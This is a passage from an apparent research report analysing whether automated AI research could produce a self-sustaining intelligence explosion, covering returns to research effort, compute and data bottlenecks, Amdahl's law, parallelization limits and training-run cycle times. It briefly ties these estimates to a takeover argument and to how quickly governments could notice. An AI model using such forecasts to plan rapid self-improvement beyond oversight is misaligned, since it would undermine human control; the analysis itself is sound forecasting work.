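AI companies were rapidly buying chips in the years these estimates cover, which may have made r look too high for a loop with a fixed supply of chips. One reason is that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite an example from Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), in which the transformer brings large performance gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low. Suppose that a new design halves the compute needed for small training runs but cuts it by a factor of 20 for large ones. A developer that trains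 only small models would record one doubling of efficiency, while one that moves to large models would record more than four from the same invention and the same research effort. The second developer's r would be more than four times as high, and much of the difference would come from its chips.

Ho and Whitfill's second method makes it possible to see how much credit compute might deserve. Instead of counting papers, they looked at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its yearly spending on compute grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year, and its staff at about 0.85, or 2.3-fold. They put the growth of training efficiency in language models at 1.1, or threefold. They weighted compute and staff by their shares of research spending, on the theory that in competitive markets an input's share of spending reflects its contribution to output. Their best guess for the share of compute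 was 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for staff:

growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r ≈ 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold. If staff accounted for all the progress, r would be 1.1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.3. The estimate of r is just as sensitive to the figure for efficiency. Using Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months, with the same growth in OpenAI's staff and compute, raises both results well above 1.

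| Growth of training efficiency | r if only staff count as input | r if staff and compute both count |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The figures in the table are for a company whose compute grows along with its staff. To adapt them to a loop without new chips, Ho and Whitfill use a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which a 1% increase in an input raises output by a fixed percentage. If compute accounts for two thirds of the increase in output when both inputs grow by the same percentage, labour accounts for one third. Acceleration then requires a third of r to exceed 1, which means r must be above 3.

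This correction lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63, and the 1.6 in the table to about 0.5. Only the top of the interval for language models, 3.212, stays above the threshold. Eth and Davidson made a smaller correction for the same problem, halving their range. The right size for the correction depends on how well extra labour can replace experimental compute, which the historical estimates of r do not measure.

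Even the two-thirds share is a guess. Ho and Whitfill thought it could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.75, which would require an r above 2.4 at the low end and above 4 at the high end. AI companies could measure the share, since they know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures.

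Ho and Whitfill also propose experiments, because spending records alone would not show what caused past progress. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful innovations they find. Another would retrain models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. If better data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would think a fast software-driven loop less likely.

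## Compute and experiments as a limit

In the formula behind Ho and Whitfill's threefold correction, enough extra researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips. That may not be true of AI research. Testing an idea usually means training a model, which occupies chips for hours or weeks. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 500,000 chips for experiments, or 500 chips each. If it replaces the researchers with a million AI systems and buys no chips, each system gets half a chip. The systems can do far more reading, reasoning and coding than the old staff, but they can't test more ideas unless they find ways to test them with less compute.

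### Three uses for the same chips

AI research uses chips for experiments, for training the final model, and for running finished models, including those that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate inputs. In their model, experiments and AI workers improve the algorithms, and training compute turns better algorithms into a more capable system.

Projections of the future AI workforce, such as Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million workers, are based only on the chips that run models. If its stock of chips is fixed, a company that wants more AI workers has to take chips from customers, experiments or training. OpenAI has begun to shift chips toward AI workers. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the figure, think spending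 on this is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, but no company has published the numbers.

Experiments seem to take most research and development compute. They took an estimated 90% of OpenAI's in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for several Chinese companies and the OLMo 3 models. Developers probably wouldn't spend so much on experiments if clever reasoning could easily replace them at current prices. They might choose differently if reasoning became a thousand times cheaper.

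### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. For AI research, the standard formula with a constant elasticity is

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. F is the resulting research input, which replaces E in Jones's equation. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas function that Ho and Whitfill used.

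The table applies the formula with equal weights (γ = 0.5) and fixed compute. Each entry is the factor by which research input rises. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 10 | just under 2 |
| 1,000,000 times | 250,500 | 1,000 | 24 | just under 2 |
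| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 2 |

At σ = 0.5 both exponents inside the brackets are −1, and the formula becomes F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). As L grows, the term 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and research input F approaches 2K, a ceiling that only more compute can raise. The formula implies a ceiling of this kind if and only if σ is below 1.

The height of the ceiling matters as much as its existence. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a value equivalent to σ = 0.83 limits software progress to about 30 times its current pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. That limit would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a year's progress at the current pace to happen in about 12 days. Suppose that research input jumps to the ceiling of 32 in the table, that λ and β are both 1, and that the first doubling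 of algorithmic efficiency would take 4.5 months at today's pace. Five doublings would then take a little over four months, by which time the growing difficulty of research would have brought the pace back to today's level. With the ceiling of 2, this would happen after one doubling.

The ceiling also depends on γ. Ho and Whitfill's best guess for compute's share of research spending was two thirds. If compute has that weight, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to under 8. A σ below 1 therefore undermines premise 3, the self-sustaining loop, more directly than premise 4, the large and rapid gain. Premise 4 is seriously weakened only if σ is well below 1 or compute has a large weight.

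Many forecasts assume an answer to whether compute limits algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute is a limit and labour isn't, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the model. This assumption rules out a software-driven explosion, as the paper acknowledges. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation makes the opposite simplification. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of when AI labour can replace human labour, leaves a full account of compute's several roles to future research.

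### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They first worked out when software progress alone would produce an explosion, by which they mean growth in algorithmic efficiency that keeps accelerating without limit. They hold chips and human staff fixed and assume that AI systems can fully replace human researchers. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

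| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

When σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, however many AI researchers the company runs. Once input reaches that ceiling, research can speed up only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But if that were so, a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible".

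Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses more compute per employee. If a 1% rise in relative wages leads to a 2% rise in compute per employee, σ is 2. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that AI systems had contributed no research labour before 2025.

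Their baseline estimate, which measures compute as the total amount of calculation available for experiments, is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if chips and researchers can replace each other.

The alternative version counts "frontier experiments", which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. It divides experimental compute by training compute, so if both grow tenfold, the company can run no more experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as if they had no substitute. The estimate is σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable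 from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with a different way of calculating compute prices:

| Data | Observations | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
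| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the adjustment to compute prices brings the baseline σ below 1, which in the paper's model makes an explosion implausible rather than possible. With a standard error of 0.67, the baseline estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

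The weakest part of the data is experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it by company and year, so they set it at one third of training compute throughout, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This conflicts with the estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong", because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

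The problem also weakens one of their reasons for taking the frontier version seriously. They argue that if the baseline were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not affect the estimated σ, but it moves the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. However, their figures for experimental compute are training compute divided by three, so controlling for training compute removes all the variation in experimental compute. The estimate then depends only on whether companies changed their headcount when relative prices changed, and a σ near zero means that headcount hardly responded. Companies that were hiring as fast as they could, whatever the price, would produce the same pattern.

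Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings "inconclusive" in September 2026. The paper's main contribution is the point that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

### Cheaper experiments

Forethought's report on automated AI research argues that the need for compute and experiments need not prevent rapid capability gain. Better algorithms reduce the compute that an experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. If better algorithms made it possible to train a system of GPT-3's size on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

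Whether this removes the limit depends on what the company does with its gains. Suppose it has enough chips for one final training run and nine experiments of the same size, and better algorithms then cut the compute needed for any given capability to a tenth. If the company keeps testing ideas on models of the old capability, it can run 90 experiments. But it will probably also want a better final model that would have needed ten times as much compute under the old algorithms. If it has to test ideas on models that capable, each experiment takes as many chips as before, and it can still run only nine.

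Efficiency gains don't help in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version because they raise the effective size of the experiments and of the final run by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Chan and colleagues likewise write in a note that better algorithms "do not by themselves resolve this potential bottleneck". As the number of AI researchers grows, each has a smaller share of the nine experiments.

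In the case with 90 experiments, by contrast, a gain in efficiency multiplies both the AI workforce and the number of experiments. Because the formula has constant returns to scale, doubling both inputs doubles research input whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1. Neither of Whitfill and Wu's versions covers this possibility, since the baseline counts physical compute and in the frontier version experiments grow in step with training runs. A low σ therefore stops the loop only if experiments at the old scale lose their value.

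### Learning from small experiments

If a company keeps its experiments at the same scale while its final models improve, it has to extrapolate further and further from those experiments. Extrapolation already works in some cases; for example, Forethought points out that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Performance often improves smoothly with compute, so researchers can fit a curve to small runs and extend it.

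Predicting how a known design will perform with more compute is easier than telling which of two new designs will be better at full size. A method that looks useless in small runs may be valuable in large ones, as with the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the main training phase, was 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would give gains of about 8-fold at small scale and 98-fold at the frontier. A team that tested ideas only on small models would see a fraction of the benefit and might discard some of the best ideas. It could still find them if their advantage grew visibly across a series of small runs of different sizes.

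Even reliable extrapolation doesn't necessarily change the long-run result. Whitfill and Wu include it in their frontier version as a multiplier. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full one, the company can run a thousand times as many. A constant multiplier raises the starting number of experiments but leaves σ and the condition for an explosion unchanged. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation as the loop ran. In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency rises 512-fold, so a company that started with experiments at a thousandth of full scale and never enlarged them would end up drawing conclusions from runs at about one 500,000th of the frontier. Chan and colleagues think that more research could plausibly improve extrapolation, but say that better data are needed to settle whether experiments must grow.

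### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers could also get more from each experiment. Forethought expects that, with abundant labour, they would remove bugs before a run starts, concentrate on the most promising ideas, analyse every result in depth and stop a run once the result is clear. Human researchers already do all of this, but their time is scarce. A company with millions of AI workers could assign hundreds of them to plan a single experiment.

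There is some evidence that AI systems can choose experiments well. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes outperformed human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgement separately from programming. An AI system acts as the researcher, deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. The researcher has 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip to get the best score it can. This resembles the position of an AI worker with half a chip, although success with so little compute doesn't show that the same judgement would hold for frontier models.

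Choosing experiments better can raise productivity only so far. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect selection would make the same chips ten times as productive, and further gains would have to come from making each successful experiment more valuable. A tenfold gain would be enough for a large burst of progress, but it wouldn't sustain a feedback loop through many doublings.

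Forethought adds that research could shift towards work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model, or even to systems that people or AI design explicitly, without training. It concedes that such workarounds might slow progress and substantially lower r. Of all these replies, only the combination of experiments that need less compute and improving extrapolation clearly gets stronger as the loop continues, but small-scale evidence is also least informative about this reply.

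### Trials that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers random compute budgets, which would measure the limit directly. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found almost as many improvements as the others, a fixed stock of chips would be a weak limit. They also proposed taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in large ones to see how often the gains persist.

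Ho and Whitfill doubt that such trials would settle the whole dispute. Only a few companies have enough compute to test an algorithm at frontier scale, and researchers could still use the wrong model to interpret the results. Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking whether past advances came mainly from the companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they worked. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it would be more useful to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as the amount of data AI systems need to learn them. Such research would help predict when full automation will happen, but it wouldn't show what happens afterwards if the stock of chips stays fixed.

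In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised trial of labour and compute among the data they wanted. Because the trial would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour or, even cheaper, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not be precise enough. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research input by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. With ten times the researchers, research input rises 1.8-fold or 4.3-fold, and with a thousand times, the two results differ by a factor of more than 100. A trial with AI labour could test increases that large, since a company can run a thousand copies of a system much more easily than it can hire a thousand people. It would also measure the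 kind of labour that matters for the loop.

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, but no results from such a trial seem to have appeared by early October 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents. In 312 runs, agents that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 among runs by the same agent and model. But nobody assigned compute use at random, and an agent may continue for longer because its search is going well. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 permitted experiments, using methods that needed less compute. The benchmark therefore suggests that compute helps even when the number of experiments is the same, but it can't show how much a lack of compute would hold back a better researcher.

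### Data as a parallel limit

Data could also limit the loop, since a better algorithm may be of little use without suitable training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human demonstrations may not fill the gap, because people will struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them.

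Developers have found a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from its own attempts because their success can be checked automatically. AI systems could also filter existing data, write new problems and build practice environments, so Ho and Whitfill accept that a software-driven explosion is possible even if most progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has made better use of data. If so, models could learn more from a fixed supply of data each year.

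These methods ease the shortage of data partly by using more compute, since generating each attempt takes chip time. They also work best where results can be checked quickly. An AI system can measure within hours whether a change makes a small training run more efficient, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

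## Tasks left to people, parallel work and the time each cycle takes

Even if ideas, chips and data stayed plentiful, the feedback loop could be slow because people might still do part of the research, some steps can't start until others have finished, and a new system can take months to train. Models built on Jones's equation usually leave out these delays because progress in them is a smooth curve that depends only on the amount of research labour and the difficulty of finding ideas.

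### When people keep a tenth of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI systems could take over 90 days of the work. People spend the other ten days choosing the question and checking the results. If the AI systems do their part ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 19 days. If they then become another ten times faster, it takes 10.9 days. However fast they become, the project still takes at least the ten days that people need, so it can't be sped up more than tenfold. If people's tasks took only one of the original 100 days, the limit would be a hundredfold.

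Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Karthik Duraisamy's blog post *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to scientific research. If AI does a fraction f of the work S times as fast as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

| Share of time that AI takes over (f) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI needs no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
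| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

The fraction f is a share of time, which can differ a lot from a share of tasks or output. If writing code takes a quarter of a project's time and AI does all of it instantly, the project goes only a third faster. Claude's 80% share of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 is therefore weak evidence about f.

A limit of ten would still allow an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. But a fixed limit eventually makes premise 3 false, because once the automated steps take almost no time, better AI systems add almost no speed.

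People freed from the automated tasks could help with the remaining ones, but this works well for some tasks and badly for others. Ten times as many reviewers can check ten times as many results, but they may not be able to check any single result faster. A company can still keep many people involved without slowing the loop much, as long as the loop doesn't have to wait long for them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) similarly argues that the share of each improvement that survives the development process can stay high with substantial human participation, provided that people evaluate and integrate the AI systems' contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous process can do worse if its results fail evaluation.

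Economists call a related idea "cost disease". In the 1960s, William Baumol argued that activities whose productivity barely improves take up a growing share of costs and hold back the growth of the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a founding work for the economics of recursive self-improvement. The paper derives conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. In its model, production needs many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks machines can't do hold growth back even when machines do everything else almost for free.

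This is the same problem as the shortage of experimental compute, with human labour as the scarce input. Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity formula with σ set to 0.5 and a weight of 1 − f on human work. If people still do a tenth of the work, the speed-up can't exceed ten when σ is 0.5, but it could reach tens of thousands when σ is 0.83. The higher σ is, the more easily a company can work around the missing human contribution. For example, if AI systems lack an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are promising, they might test every idea instead, if each test takes few resources.

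In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats three quantities as determining how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. The strength of bottlenecks is the hardest to measure. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks in AI research will stay hard to automate, or on how strongly those tasks would constrain progress.

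### Automating fast enough

The limit of ten applies only while people still do a tenth of the work. If AI systems halve the human share every six months, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the limit rises from 10 to 20 to 40. It could keep rising until AI systems do everything, or until they reach a task they can't learn or people refuse to hand over.

A steady fall in the share of tasks left to people isn't enough by itself to keep AI progress accelerating. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI progress helps research in two ways. Greater capability lets AI systems perform more of the tasks, and greater efficiency gets more work out of the same chips on the tasks they already perform. With a fixed supply of chips and human labour, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and extra gains in one can't make up for too little of the other. If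 only efficiency improves, the AI workforce becomes huge but has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone leads to full automation by a workforce that then stops growing.

In the paper, Karthik Tadepalli calibrated the model with data on recent AI progress and found that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is close to the threshold. When he drew the uncertain parameters at random many times, 49% of the draws produced self-sustaining acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, accounting for 45% of it. The 49% is better read as a sign of how little is known about the parameters than as a forecast. Estimates of efficiency progress differed widely in the work on r, and a model that depends on them can hardly give a firmer answer.

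### Software and hardware together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the supply of chips is fixed. The amount of AI labour depends on computing power multiplied by how efficiently the AI runs, so better chips and better algorithms both enlarge the AI workforce, which can then improve both further. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

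A simplified example shows how a small contribution from hardware could matter. Suppose that AI systems do all software research, where the returns are r_s, and that a 1% rise in AI labour raises effective labour in hardware research by h per cent. If the returns in hardware research are r_h, progress accelerates when

r_s + h × r_h > 1

With r_s at 0.8, the software loop alone fades. The historical data on chip density gave an r of about 5. If AI has only a 5% effect on hardware research (h = 0.05), the sum is 0.8 + (0.05 × 5) = 1.05, just above the threshold of 1.

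Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI systems do all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors. Growth became singular within six years. This may give little warning, because in the simplest equations of this kind the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Growth would be only twice as fast as at the start after three years, six times as fast one year before the singularity, and 72 times as fast one month before it. The model would have to fail at some point in that last stretch, and how much capability has risen by then depends on when it fails.

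Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson, cautiously cite this as showing that fast automation of both software and hardware research could "in principle" trigger an explosion despite the remaining tasks. We can't tell whether real automation would be fast enough without the missing data about those tasks.

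The hardware loops also take much longer to complete. A company can use a better AI system in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. A takeover argument that depends on a large gain within months therefore rests mainly on software, which is the fastest loop but the one Forethought considers least likely to sustain acceleration. The hardware loops could still produce a large gain, but governments would have time to notice the factories being built.

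### How many researchers can work at once

A company with millions of automated researchers has to find useful work for all of them at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A manufacturer who doubles all the inputs can make at least twice as many goods by running the same process twice. Two research teams that do the same work discover no more than one, because two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them in parallel and combine the results.

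Jones's equation allows for some duplication, since λ can be below 1, but λ stays constant however large the workforce becomes. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. The equation therefore allows any pace of progress, given enough researchers. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

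We can't tell from historical estimates of λ where such a ceiling lies. In Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers has usually been the more important limit, so the ceiling has had little effect on past data. The number of researchers working on chip density rose 18-fold over four decades. Replacing a few thousand researchers with the equivalent of 20 million, as Chan and colleagues think possible, would multiply the workforce several thousand times. Using a constant λ assumes that the pattern from the smaller increase would still hold for the much larger one.

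Trammell expects two obstacles in AI research. The first is the "serial depth" of experiments, meaning that some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs a technical advance, such as faster chips, to shorten each one. The second obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers would have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their discoveries. They can't avoid this by trying everything at once, because even if each adjustable number in a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be far too many possible models to store, let alone test.

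He therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let researchers work at the same time. His example is Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents. The effective research input is the raw research labour or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller.

A simplified version fits into the equation used so far. Suppose that each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by p per cent. Once the workforce exceeds that number, adding more copies has no effect, and progress accelerates only if r × p is above 1. With Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39, there are three possible outcomes:

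- If p is at least 1, coordination keeps up with the workforce, and the original result holds.
- If p is between 0.72 and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If p is 0.72 or less, automation may raise the pace at first, but the pace doesn't keep rising.

Small differences in p change the timing a lot. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. If p is 0.8 and the ceiling applies from the start, the same rise takes about four and a half years.

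Nobody has measured p. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. Such a jump would raise the starting pace without changing p. As the examples with an initial tenfold speed-up showed, a faster start can be enough for a large gain even if progress then slows.

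Progress could also speed up without more copies. Each AI system could become a better researcher, and a company that can't use more copies could give its existing ones more time to reason. Developers could also make copies that think differently from one another. Trammell notes that copies of the same model currently share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

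Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. He objects to forecasts, especially of timing, that rely only on historical returns. In his model, an r below 1 would still count against a self-sustaining loop, but an r above 1 no longer establishes one. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the training of the small language model NanoGPT more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show when additional agents start to duplicate work, and how far better coordination tools can postpone that point. Past improvements on such a problem could also help show whether more agents would have sped up progress. Separate teams could have found them at the same time if most work independently of one another, but more agents would not have helped much if each one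 depends on the last.

### The time for one turn of the loop

Some steps have to follow others, so each full cycle of the loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, the time from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it in research. He shows that it determines whether singular growth is possible.

Models based on differential equations assume that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In Ord's model, capability rises in steps instead. The nth turn of the loop takes a time T_n and adds a gain ΔA_n. Capability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if

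- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a fixed level however many cycles there are. If the cycle times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period and carry capability past every level.

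Singular growth, in which capability reaches infinity in a finite time, requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so singular growth is impossible. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is about 20 months, so singular growth is possible. The size of the gains matters much less, because when generation times shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount of capability in each generation leads to infinity.

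| Time for each turn | Gain from each turn | What happens to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Always three months | Doubles capability | Exponential growth, 16-fold a year |
| Always three months | Multiplies capability by a factor that keeps rising | Faster than exponential, but always finite |
| Halves each time | Doubles capability | Infinite at a finite date |
| Halves each time | Adds the same amount | Infinite at a finite date |
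| Halves each time | Adds half as much as the last turn | Levels off |

Solomonoff's model of AI systems that speed up their own chips meets both conditions, since its doubling times add up to a finite total (2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years). If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips, the model no longer meets the first condition, and chip speed eventually grows 16-fold a year.

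Growth can be fast without reaching infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues put the current growth in software efficiency at about sixfold a year. Growth can also be faster than exponential even if the generation time stays constant. If each generation takes one month and the gains are 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, capability rises about 310-fold in the first year, compared with threefold at a steady 10%. Ord uses the same pattern to warn against treating rising growth rates as a sign of singular growth.

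His theorem therefore leaves self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion possible, but forecasters can no longer derive a date from the returns alone. In Jones's equation, an r above 1 under full automation always leads to infinity on a date that forecasters can calculate. When each cycle takes time, the same returns may produce acceleration without any such date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortens the generation time from human to machine speed, and would then continue exponentially at a much higher rate until capability approached a limit.

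Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about delay with a different model. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the average number of people each patient infects. In his model, it measures how strongly an improvement in AI boosts later research relative to how fast research gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The length of the cycle doesn't affect whether the number is above 1, but it limits how fast the effects can grow. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes three months, the effects can't double more often than every three months, however much research capacity increases.

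### Training runs

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant of the slow steps. Training a leading model can take three months or more. A full generation takes even longer if researchers have to develop and test ideas for the run before it starts, and evaluate the finished system before using it.

In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency rises 512-fold in about 17 months, assuming that every improvement immediately enlarges the automated workforce. The same gain takes longer if the workforce can grow only when a new system arrives, once every three months, with λ and β unchanged. It takes about two years if each new system benefits from every improvement discovered up to the day it arrives, and about three years if it benefits only from those discovered before its training run began. Progress accelerates in both cases, so the delay weakens premise 4 without refuting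 premise 3.

A company could overlap its runs, starting one and releasing a new system every month, but what it learned from one system would still take three months to reach a successor. With a fixed stock of chips, three simultaneous runs would also have to share the chips that one run used before.

Better training algorithms could shorten training runs. If training efficiency has risen 16-fold, a company can produce a system of the old capability in about six days instead of three months. It can instead keep training for three months and get a system that would previously have needed 16 times as much training, or train for about three weeks and get the equivalent of four times as much. The company has to divide the improvement between shorter runs and larger gains per generation, and competition for the most capable model may favour long runs.

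Eth and Davidson considered what would happen if AI systems kept shortening the training of their successors. According to Ord, they don't suggest that this could go on indefinitely, and he expects training time to reach a minimum. In terms of the theorem, reaching that minimum would end any period of singular growth, but it might still be short enough for several generations of AI systems to fit into a month.

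A company could also avoid long training runs by improving the same model repeatedly. Developers already do this through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and better tools, and Anthropic's informal estimate put the yearly gains from such work slightly above those from better training algorithms. Some of these changes can take seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Ord doubts that the fastest loops would produce large gains by themselves, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its scaffold without changing the model would probably soon run out of improvements.

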